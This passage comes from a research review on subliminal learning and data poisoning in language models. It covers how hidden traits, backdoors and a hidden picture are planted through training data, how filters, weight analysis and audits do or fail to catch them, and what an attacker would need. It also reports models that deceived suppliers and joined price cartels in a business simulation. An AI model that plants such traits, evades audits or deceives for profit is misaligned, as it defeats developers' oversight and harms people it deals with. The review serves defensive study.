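Tuning also overturns the finding about SGD. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), LoRA students trained with SGD acquired animal preferences at least as strongly as those trained with AdamW, once the learning rate was several hundred times larger. When the researchers trained all the weights on 10,000 examples, SGD transferred the preferences weakly and AdamW failed at all eight learning rates. They also cite Feng, who succeeded in training all the weights with far more data, and Morgulis and Hewitt,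 who succeeded with Adam and a steered teacher. LoRA therefore seems to make the effect much easier to obtain from a small dataset, but it is not required. The digit network also showed the effect without LoRA.

Similar causes may explain some conflicting results for individual models. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples instead of 10,000 and searched for good training settings.

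### Meaningless structure in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe argue that a preference for owls changes the numbers a model generates because of accidental connections in its weights, similar to interference between unrelated signals. They tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then using the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. Noise should obscure meaningful associations but create more accidental ones, so its effect on the transfer should indicate which kind carries the trait.

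The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This supports the accidental account, although noise could have increased the effect in another way, for example by making the models less certain about each digit and so easier for a prompt to influence. Hadley and Gultepe say the result does not prove that noise is the only carrier.

Their other main finding conflicts with Blank and colleagues. They compared students of teachers given a preference by a prompt with students of teachers given one by an added steering vector. The steered teacher's student learned a close copy of that vector at the same layer, but the prompted teacher's student showed no such match, even where its preference was at least as strong.

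Part of this conflict may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe compared prompted students with a vector built from requests to talk about an animal, while Blank and colleagues compared them with the change that the system prompt produced. A prompt that declares a love of cats could shift the hidden state differently from a request to talk about cats, so a student could match one vector and not the other. The two groups also measured the students' hidden states at different places in the text. But Hadley and Gultepe also report that they could not train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which these differences in method explain less easily. Running both groups' measurements on the same students would help settle the conflict.

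### When the student acquires a related trait

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, asked which other preferences change when a student learns from a teacher with one trait. They trained a student for each of 30 colors and measured how much the probability of every color rose as an answer to questions such as "What's your favorite color?" They did the same for animals, cities and, in some tests, trees. The entry for teacher trait z and answer z′ is

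average over questions of log [ p(z′) after training / p(z′) before training ]

For example, if "green" rises from 2% to 8% and "emerald" from 0.1% to 0.2%, the entries are 1.39 and 0.69. A teacher with a preference for emerald actually raised "green" more than "emerald". Similar traits formed clusters in five models, and with numbers, chemical symbols, code and math solutions.

In 900 tests of subliminal learning, each with 29 competing answers, the teacher's own trait gained the most about a quarter of the time, compared with one in 30 expected by chance. In the other 75.3% of tests, at least one competing answer gained more. During training, students first shifted toward a whole group of related answers and only later toward more specific ones.

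Zhao and Zhong found that related traits tend to change the number probabilities in related ways. These clusters are a problem for the strongest form of Hadley and Gultepe's account, in which similar prompts need not produce similar data. The two findings are compatible if the link between trait and numbers is arbitrary but smooth. The entries of J can be meaningless, yet two similar changes Δ still produce similar outputs JΔ. For example, nobody could guess the numbers from the word "emerald", but the numbers for "emerald" and "green" would resemble each other.

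Zhao and Zhong also used the clusters to compare explanations. For ordinary SFT on two-digit numbers, they checked how well each measure predicted the full table of gains:

| Measure | Colors | Cities | Animals | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar changes in number probabilities | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Entangled numbers, weighted by the teacher's changes | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
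| Effect of adding the teacher prompt's vector | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The prompt's vector predicted the gains best, and entanglement hardly predicted them except for colors. The measures based on numbers used only the first number after each prompt, so they may miss signals that depend on order.

Entanglement better explains the results of *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, which studied a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The preference passed to students in seven of eight models, with effects ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking divergence tokens reduced the effect fourfold, entanglement predicted which letters transferred best, and the preference lay along a direction in the hidden state. A letter is a single token, much like a number, so overlap in the output layer may matter more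 for letters than for a broad preference. The explanations based on divergence tokens and steering vectors are compatible because they explain different things. A trait's vector could change the teacher's choice at a few positions, and training on those positions could then teach the student the vector.

### Selecting real examples that carry a trait

Logit-linear selection, from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, finds a similar signal in text that the teacher did not write. Let s be a system prompt that describes a trait, x an ordinary prompt and y an existing answer. The score is

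log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

An answer's score is positive if the trait prompt makes the answer more probable. The score of a pair of answers in a preference dataset is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

Suppose that s describes a love of owls and x asks how to store onions. With invented values, the scores might be:

| Answer | Log-probability with s | Log-probability without s | Score |
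|---|---|---|---|
| In a dark, airy cupboard (preferred) | −21.3 | −21.6 | +0.3 |
| In the fridge (rejected) | −14.9 | −14.8 | −0.1 |

The pair scores 0.4, although neither answer is related to owls. The method removes examples that openly relate to the trait, keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them without the system prompt. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, rather than the usual form of SFT.

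The theory behind the method represents a system prompt and a prompt-answer pair as two lists of roughly 10,000 numbers each. The dot product of the lists approximates the answer's log-probability. The trait prompt then corresponds to a direction, and the score measures how far an example points in that direction. Training moves the model toward the sum of the examples.

A rough calculation shows why this can work. In 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, positive or negative. Choosing the top 5% of examples would raise the average to about 0.02. If the rest of each example's direction is random, the trait adds up in proportion to the number of examples, while the rest grows only with its square root:

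| Selected examples | Cosine of their sum with the trait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |

An auditor who reads one pair sees almost nothing but advice about onions. The trait comes from which pairs were selected. Real examples are less random than this, since they share a style and a purpose whose effects also add up. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* gives these shared features as a reason selection may work less well on SFT data. In a preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer cancels much of what the two answers share. Ye and colleagues selected single answers, which lack this cancellation, and that may be why they kept only four of the eight datasets they made this way.

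The method changed the language of a model's answers and also induced animal preferences and the persona of an evil ruler. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeated it with 25,000 preference pairs that a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model selected from 740,000 to convey either flattery or misalignment. Students trained on these pairs showed more of the intended trait than students trained on random pairs. The students included four models unrelated to the one that selected the data.

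Selected data can transfer traits between unrelated models, but number lists mostly do not. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* explains the transfer of selected data by assuming that different models represent examples in roughly the same way. Under that assumption, we would expect number lists to transfer too. The difference may be that models represent ordinary sentences similarly because they learned from similar text, while nothing makes them represent random digits similarly. Phantom transfer, which also uses sentences, crosses model families too, according to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026).

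### A by-product and a search

The theorem can be restated in terms of the metagradients used in DPG. If the target metric is the negative of the loss on the trait, then for one small SGD step, the teacher's texts have an average metagradient of at least zero because a model with that trait wrote them. DPG instead has to search for texts with high metagradients.

Passing on traits without a search takes far less computation than DPG. A teacher only has to sample about 10,000 to 30,000 answers, and logit-linear selection only has to compute each answer's probability with and without a prompt. For the QR code, DPG needed millions of generated texts and repeated training runs to score them. The teacher's writing also stays ordinary, because nothing rewards it for producing gibberish.

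The drawback is poor control. Some animals do not transfer, the student may prefer green to emerald, and the result can depend on a word in the system prompt. The teacher must also have the trait already. To pass on a QR code, one could first edit the picture into a teacher's output layer and then train a student on the teacher's text. The theorem would guarantee only that the student's overall change does not oppose the teacher's. Many of the 441 pixels could still have the wrong sign, whereas DPG's target metric rewards each pixel separately.

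## Detecting and removing hidden properties

A developer who gets training text from an outside source can clean it, try to predict its effect, or train on it and examine the result. Cleaning takes the least computation, but it works only if a filter can tell the harmful examples from the others.

### Filters and paraphrasing

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested data cleaning against the method of the same name, in which a teacher model's answers to ordinary prompts pass on a hidden liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. After the method's usual filtering, the remaining answers looked like short, helpful replies. The researchers then applied further defenses, fine-tuned models on the resulting data, and asked each model to name its favorite in 50 differently worded questions. Models trained on a neutral teacher's answers almost never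 named the target.

Some defenses assumed the developer suspected poisoning but knew nothing about it. Others assumed full knowledge of the target and the method, which no real developer would have. The last column averages the results over the four targets and two student models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Defense | Poisoned examples removed | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|---|
| Removing examples at random (control) | 10% | 58% |
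| Word-frequency filter, attack unknown | 4–5% | 59% |
| Word-frequency filter, attack known | 4–5% | 60% |
| Language model judge, attack unknown | 0.1–1.2% | 57% |
| Language model judge, attack known | 1.4–5.8% | 51% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | None | 36% |

Both kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that inserts a fixed, odd-looking word. Against phantom transfer, the uninformed judge flagged a smaller share of the poisoned data than the 7.8% it flagged in a clean dataset. The informed judge's poor result is less surprising given that the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, had already screened the data during its construction, which removed most of what it could recognize.

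Some of the reductions from paraphrasing were large, though Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of answers naming Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. The share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, but with 50 questions per model, that difference could be noise.

The 11 defenses include the random control and five methods tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of those five look for examples with unusual embeddings, and they left the average at 50–63%, compared with 60% for the control. Such methods assume that most examples are clean, but the study's datasets were normally poisoned throughout, so there may have been no clean majority for the poisoned examples to stand out from.

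The fifth method was a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples. It correctly identified an example's target, or that it had none, only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the liking for Stalin but left the other three at 34–56%.

Adding clean data may help more than removing suspicious examples. The strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. But dilution does not always work. In another experiment, half the examples were clean, and the trained models still favored Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan.

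These tests did not include data from DPG. A quality filter would catch its gibberish, but probably not its more fluent paraphrases. Rewriting the paraphrases with another model might scramble a picture in the output layer, since in the earlier toy example, rewording one sentence flipped both pixels. A preference seems to survive rewording better, perhaps because it depends on broader patterns of tone and emphasis.

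### Running the data through an untrained model

Even the machine-learning researchers and language models that Ye and colleagues tested could not reliably predict a dataset's effect by reading it. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the model's own hidden states to predict the effect.

Their method runs each training example through the untrained model and records the hidden state at the last token, in every layer. It averages these states over the dataset to get one vector per layer, m. The model then answers test questions while a program changes its hidden state in each layer:

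new hidden state = old hidden state + α × m

α sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same, so this is a form of steering. The vector contains everything the examples have in common, including their format, their style and any trace of a hidden trait.

The researchers tested the method on likings and on unsafe answers. For Qwen3-14B, they compared its predictions with the results of actual fine-tuning:

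| Target | Named before training | Predicted | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close. The method predicted the right direction for Reagan but missed most of the effect, and it predicted the wrong direction for New York City. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge detected none of the four effects.

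For neutral data, the method predicted no shift toward any target. However, Wang and colleagues treated changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied between models and tasks. They also tried values of α from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the prediction. A developer who does not yet know the outcome would need another way to choose α.

To test safety, the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions that did not mention safety. Its rate of unsafe answers to attack prompts rose from 40.75% to 44.85%, compared with a predicted 52.10%. The predictions took between a tenth and about a quarter of the GPU time needed for fine-tuning. Every example in the datasets for likings carried the bias, and the researchers left tests of mixed biased and ordinary examples for later work.

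### Forecasting misbehavior

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this dataset increase this kind of misbehavior?" It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions on each kind of misbehavior. They counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change from harmless fine-tuning.

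Language models were poor forecasters when prompted directly. On a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Models that forecast their own behavior did worse than chance.

A system that split the problem into parts did better. GPT-5 sampled 100–200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and wrote a report on any harmful patterns. A model then used the report to rate how strongly the data pushed toward each kind of misbehavior. Logistic regression combined four numbers:

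- the rating for the misbehavior in question
- the highest rating for any misbehavior, as a measure of how broadly harmful the data is
- how often this misbehavior had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how often the untrained model already chose the misaligned answer

This system was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test set. Its AUROC was 0.80, meaning a random "yes" case received a higher forecast than a random "no" case 80% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%, the approximate share of "yes" cases in the original test set. These results are more impressive because the test used new datasets and five models stronger than any in the system's training data.

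The regression relied mainly on the measure of broad harm, so the system may be better at recognizing harmful datasets than at predicting which misbehavior will follow. Most of the harmful datasets contained flawed answers, although the flaws were subtle enough for a safety monitor to miss. A system that starts by reading the data has less evidence to use when the text shows no flaw.

Chen and colleagues also used their ratings to remove examples from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Models trained on the rest usually did better on the multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in open-ended conversations.

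### Putting a hidden trait into words

When a prompted teacher writes a dataset, the prompt leaves statistical traces even in lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* presents SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt to explain those traces. For any candidate system prompt s, the untrained model's average loss on the data is

average loss = randomness of the teacher's answers + D(s)

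Here D(s) measures how much the model's probabilities with prompt s differ from the teacher's. It can't be negative, and it is zero for the teacher's own prompt, so with unlimited, unfiltered data, no other prompt could achieve a lower loss.

Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE works in stages:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors in place of the system prompt and tunes them to lower the loss on the dataset. The model's weights stay fixed.
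2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model describe the vectors in words.
3. It builds the description sentence by sentence. In each round, it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, tests every new draft as a system prompt on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

The main test used number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE was run five times per animal, and 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the right animal. An earlier method that also asks the model to describe tuned vectors succeeded in 17 runs, while seven other search methods never named the animal. The average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the teachers' actual prompts, so SALVE closed about three-quarters of the gap between the default and actual prompts.

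SALVE also worked on real preference pairs that logit-linear selection had chosen to convey flattery or misalignment. For almost every model tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an auditor could identify the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly selected pairs almost never led the auditor to either trait. However, recovered prompts can contain made-up details, such as a remark about being judgmental about carbs in one prompt from the flattery data.

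A trait in the data does not always reach the student. SALVE recovered animal preferences from data that had almost no effect on Llama students under the usual LoRA training. But the same models acquired the preferences when the researchers added 16 random tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the matrix that converts input tokens into numbers. So a developer who sees no effect under one training setup can't assume the dataset is safe under another.

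The argument behind SALVE does not apply to DPG. In DPG the hidden goal is in the rewards, so even a perfect description of the generator's prompt would reveal nothing suspicious.

### Comparing weights before and after training

After training, a developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference, ΔW, usually contains millions of small changes, so the problem is to find the important ones. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

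ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, v, by adding a vector in one output direction, u. The number σ is the strength of the response, and the strongest parts come first. Zhong and Raghunathan took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer and recorded how closely the model's hidden states matched each direction during normal use. An input raises an alarm if its match with any direction falls outside the recorded range.

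If all inputs come from the same source, the chance that the newest of n inputs sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after 500,000 inputs the rate would be at most about 0.5%.

The main test involved backdoors, secret triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan report detecting 93–100% of triggered responses across nine setups, with false alarms below 1%, but their detailed results include one model with a detection rate of only 67%. They attribute this to trigger words that also appeared in normal traffic, and got a much better result with different words. For three models trained to forget certain knowledge, the method detected 36%, 91% and 95% of responses about the forgotten topics, with at most 1.8% false alarms.

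The method needs both sets of weights but not the training data. It raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so an audit that uses ordinary conversations would miss a trigger that never occurs in them.

Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, read a trait directly from a LoRA update, without running the student. Their weight lens first finds a direction for each candidate word by comparing the original model's hidden state for that word with its average for the other candidates. It then scores the word by how strongly the update writes in that direction:

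score(w) = sum over matrices of |d_wᵀ ΔW|²

Here d_w is the unit vector in the word's direction. Suppose a toy model has hidden states of two numbers, and the rows of ΔW are (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0), so the output of ΔW always lies along (0.6, 0.8).

| Word | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |
| kitten | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.92 |
| hat | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

The experiment used 30 students, each trained on number lists from a teacher that loved one of three animals or three colors. The trait ranked first among 12,688 English words for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. For the other six, a closely related word ranked first, "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. Ranking 30 possible answers by how much training had raised their probability put the right trait first for only five students.

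The lens always ranks some word first, even for a student with no trait. To tell whether a student has a trait, Amjith and colleagues compared each score with the scores from ten students of neutral teachers. For the English words, this perfectly separated 54 students with traits from the neutral ones. The test covered only simple preferences in one model, and the method requires a list of candidates that includes the trait or something similar.

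### Audits and models that describe themselves

A developer can also question the trained model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 56 models with planted behaviors, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, and then trained the models not to confess. A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

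The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text instead of as a conversation. Tools that examined the suspect model's hidden states helped less, and one that steered it toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered model's answers included false confessions.

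The training method mattered at least as much. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, but in only 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. For the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that regenerating the training data with a different process made a planted behavior harder to read from a model's internals. Success on one set of models with planted behaviors may therefore be a poor predictor of success on others.

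AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behavior and wrong guesses are not penalized. Its training data also openly showed or described the behaviors, so they were hidden from the auditor but not from someone who could read the data.

Draganov and colleagues questioned models that had acquired likings through phantom transfer. A judge suspected a problem in all tests of a model with a simple liking for Reagan, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning was much less effective when the liking appeared only after a trigger.

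An introspection adapter is a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own behavior when asked. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, and trained a single adapter to work on all of them. At test time, they attached the same adapter to a new model that started from the same base.

The adapter raised the AuditBench agent's success rate to 59%, and 50 of the 56 models described their behavior correctly at least once. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's advantage may be small.

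A more relevant test used nine models trained to answer harmful requests in a cipher. The training data was either harmless or encrypted, so reading it might reveal nothing. The top five descriptions included the correct behavior in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The descriptions mentioned the willingness to help with harmful requests but not the cipher.

The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. A model with none of the behaviors from the adapter's training often reports one anyway. In a test for deliberate underperformance, two models with this behavior reported it in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models without it also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. Building the adapter also requires hundreds of training runs, although applying it to another model takes little computation.

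### Patterns with no effect on behavior

These detection methods differ in what they need and in which properties researchers used to test them.

| Method | Tested on | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and paraphrasing | Likings, with and without a trigger | Training data |
| Adding the average hidden state | Likings and unsafe answers | Training data and original weights |
| Alignment forecasting | 16 kinds of misbehavior | Training data, the original model's answers and results of earlier runs |
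| SALVE | Likings, flattery and misalignment | Training data and a model's weights |
| Singular vectors | Backdoors and forgotten knowledge | Weights before and after, plus user inputs |
| Weight lens | Likings for animals, colors, patterns and art styles | LoRA update and original weights |
| AuditBench agent | 14 planted behaviors | Chat, plus weights for some tools |
| Introspection adapter | Planted behaviors, encrypted attacks and underperformance | Trained weights and many models with the same base |

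None of these tests involved a pattern in the weights with no behavioral effect. The weight lens test came closest. When Amjith and colleagues used their students to interpret prompts for an image generator, the preferred colors hardly ever appeared in the pictures, yet the lens ranked the preferred color first for 14 of 15 students. But the preferences still affected behavior, because they changed what the students wrote.

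A behavioral test uses only a model's outputs, so it cannot distinguish two sets of weights that give the same outputs for every input. For example, someone could hide 768 numbers in GPT-2 by adding them as a vector to every row of a separate output layer, which does not affect the model's answers.

The QR code differs slightly because changing its 441 weights does alter some scores. If the numbers in the hidden state are around 1, changing 21 weights per token by up to 0.0005 each alters that token's score by at most about 0.01 and its probability by about 1%. Training also changes millions of other weights, which would mask this effect. Even a tester who noticed that commas had become 1% more likely would have no reason to suspect a QR code.

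Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that testing inputs and outputs is not enough to rule out misalignment that stays concealed until a model is trained further. They argue that certifying a model requires examining its weights, the update rule or its behavior after an update.

Access to the weights is not enough to guarantee that a hidden property will be found. Zhong and Raghunathan did not analyze the output layer, and their method would probably miss the QR code even there. If all the layer's weights changed by similar amounts, the QR code would account for only 0.001% of the total squared change, too little to affect the strongest directions. The weight lens would also miss the code because it looks for words.

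The simplest approach is to subtract one output layer from the other and draw the signs of the differences as black and white pixels. Anyone who did this for GPT-2 and looked at the right corner would see the QR code. A program could also search the whole layer for the three squares in a QR code's corners. Finding a pattern of unknown shape, scattered over unknown weights, would be much harder.

A lower norm is easy to measure, but the developer would need to know how much ordinary fine-tuning changes the norm. A secret response should affect behavior only after the right prompt, and no auditor would guess a sequence of 256 random tokens.

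### Removing a property

A developer who can name an unwanted trait can try to stop the model from learning it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the examples in two stages of training. They tried four remedies in the second stage: removing the tokens that showed the trait, subtracting a score for the trait from the reward, steering the model toward the trait during training, and adding a prompt that asked for it.

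The last two remedies encourage a trait during training so that the weights need to change less to produce it. For example, the researchers train the model with a prompt that asks for overconfidence, then remove the prompt, and much of the overconfidence disappears. All four remedies could reduce the planted traits, though removing tokens was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer. These traits were visible in the data. SALVE might name a hidden trait so that the remedies could target it, but Bhalla and colleagues did not test this combination.

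If investigators can't name the trait, the safest option is to return to a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from before training on the suspicious data, and leave that data out of any further training. This removes everything the data caused, as long as the checkpoint is clean. Retraining the checkpoint on the same data would probably bring the property back, as it did for most of the datasets that Ye and colleagues retested.

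Further training of the affected model on clean data is less certain to work. The secret responses in *Winter Soldier* survived it, but nobody has tested whether a picture would also survive.

Changing the optimizer is also untested as a defense against pictures. Thrush and colleagues found that only Adam-based scores produced a perfect picture, but they were comparing ways to find the data. On the first step, SGD and a fresh Adam optimizer move each weight in the same direction. Over 96 steps they could diverge, and some pixels would probably flip, though nobody knows how many. For animal preferences, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* suggests that switching to SGD offers little protection.

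Number lists mostly lose their effect when the student and teacher have different base models, but phantom transfer often still works. Draganov and colleagues found that after training on answers from a Gemma 3 teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers, Llama 3.1 8B in 74%, and Gemma 4 12B, the model most closely related to the teacher, in only 6%. A developer therefore can't predict from the model family alone whether a model will be affected.

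Researchers have not tested whether the same training text would implant a picture in a different base model. A model with another tokenizer would have different tokens in the same corner of its output layer, and its hidden states would also differ. Training would then push the weights in that corner in directions unrelated to the picture, so the decoded pixels should look close to random.

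## Risks, costs and legitimate uses

Training can give a model an unwanted property even if nobody intended it. Anthropic reported an accident of this kind in May 2026.

### An accident at Anthropic

According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. The company found that this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

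Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a dataset whose effect was discovered after deployment. Anthropic instead refers to training environments, which usually means tasks for reinforcement learning, not texts for SFT. It does not explain how it traced the dishonesty to this training or how much of it the training caused. The effect may not have been hidden. If the tasks rewarded profitable deals, a model could have learned to lie to get them, and someone reading its negotiations might have noticed the lies.

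Removing the training had a price. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Anthropic gives these final balances:

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 fell for scammers more often and negotiated worse deals. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by the model, whereas Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both deceived others to make money. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did.

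Removing this training may also have made the model worse at resisting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, thinks it probably did, but the test results are mixed. When the models used a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 7.14% of single attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.46% against Opus 4.7. In a web browser, 31.5% succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 40.0% against Opus 4.7, but the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

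The improvement in honesty did not carry over to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, reports that the model falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. The cause may have been different this time, but removing one part of the training evidently did not prevent later models from learning similar behavior.

### What an attacker would need

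To use DPG against someone else's model, an attacker would need a copy of that model or a closely related one, knowledge of how the developer will train it, control over some of the training data, and enough compute. The QR code experiment met all of these conditions.

| Requirement | QR code experiment | Evidence from easier or harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | Same GPT-2 weights in the search and the final test | Many behavior datasets transfer to other models, but nobody has tested pictures |
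| Training setup | Same optimizer and number of steps | Spanish stories also worked in longer training with different software |
| Share of the data | All 98,304 texts | Untested for pictures |
| Compute | 200 training runs of GPT-2, with metagradients | Behavior searches used one training step per round |

An outsider can't copy the weights of a closed model, but an open model's weights are public. Many developers also use the default settings of popular training software. If such a developer fine-tunes an open model on a single downloaded dataset, whoever made the dataset controls all the fine-tuning text. These conditions are close to those of the QR code experiment.

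Thrush and colleagues used GPT-2 for the longer training runs because they could not afford a larger model, but a well-funded attacker may be able to. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one round with 12.6 million tokens and a 70-billion-parameter target would take about 5 × 10^18 operations. If metagradients multiplied this by four, 200 rounds would take about 4 × 10^21 operations, or roughly 3,000 hours on one H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed. Memory and software would be harder problems, since a single training state would take up 840 gigabytes and existing metagradient code is slower than ordinary training code.

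An attacker who only wants to pass on a preference can use a prompted teacher instead of DPG. More precise goals, such as putting a picture in the output layer, may require DPG, but most attackers would have little use for such a picture.

### When 250 documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents to plant a simple backdoor, rather than a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, as earlier studies assumed. Supplying a fixed percentage would be impractical for the largest models, because someone who plants documents on the public web controls only a tiny share of the data.

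Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's writing with and without the trigger, and considered an increase of 50 a success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

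Souly and colleagues then tested other backdoors. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. When they trained Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

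The number of poisoned examples seemed to matter more than their share of the training data for the secret responses in *Winter Soldier*, but the share mattered more for the hidden preferences in phantom transfer.

One possible reason is that a trigger or a random secret prompt almost never appears in clean text, so clean examples hardly affect the model's learned response to it. They may affect a general liking more, because they also teach the model how to respond to ordinary questions.

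A picture has the same problem, since ordinary text changes the same weights. Suppose under SGD, each generated text raises the weight for a white pixel by 2 units and each ordinary text lowers it by 1. The pixel comes out white only if generated texts make up more than a third of the data. With 250 generated texts, it would be white in a dataset of 700 texts and black in a dataset of 800. Ordinary text would push some other pixels in the right direction by chance, but nearly all the pixels in a picture need to be correct.

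A search could prepare for this by mixing ordinary text into every training run of the target model, so that the generator learns to compensate. It is unknown whether this would work when generated text is only a small share of the training data. The figure of 250 documents is therefore weak evidence of how much data a picture or a subtle change in behavior would need.

### Whether traits grow over generations

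A side effect would be more dangerous if it became stronger each time a new model trained on an older model's output. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

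The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed a trait. This seed model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. The new model then wrote the data for the next cycle. Every cycle started from the original weights, so only the text could carry the trait forward. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as growing if any model from the fourth cycle onward scored at least 15 points above the seed model.

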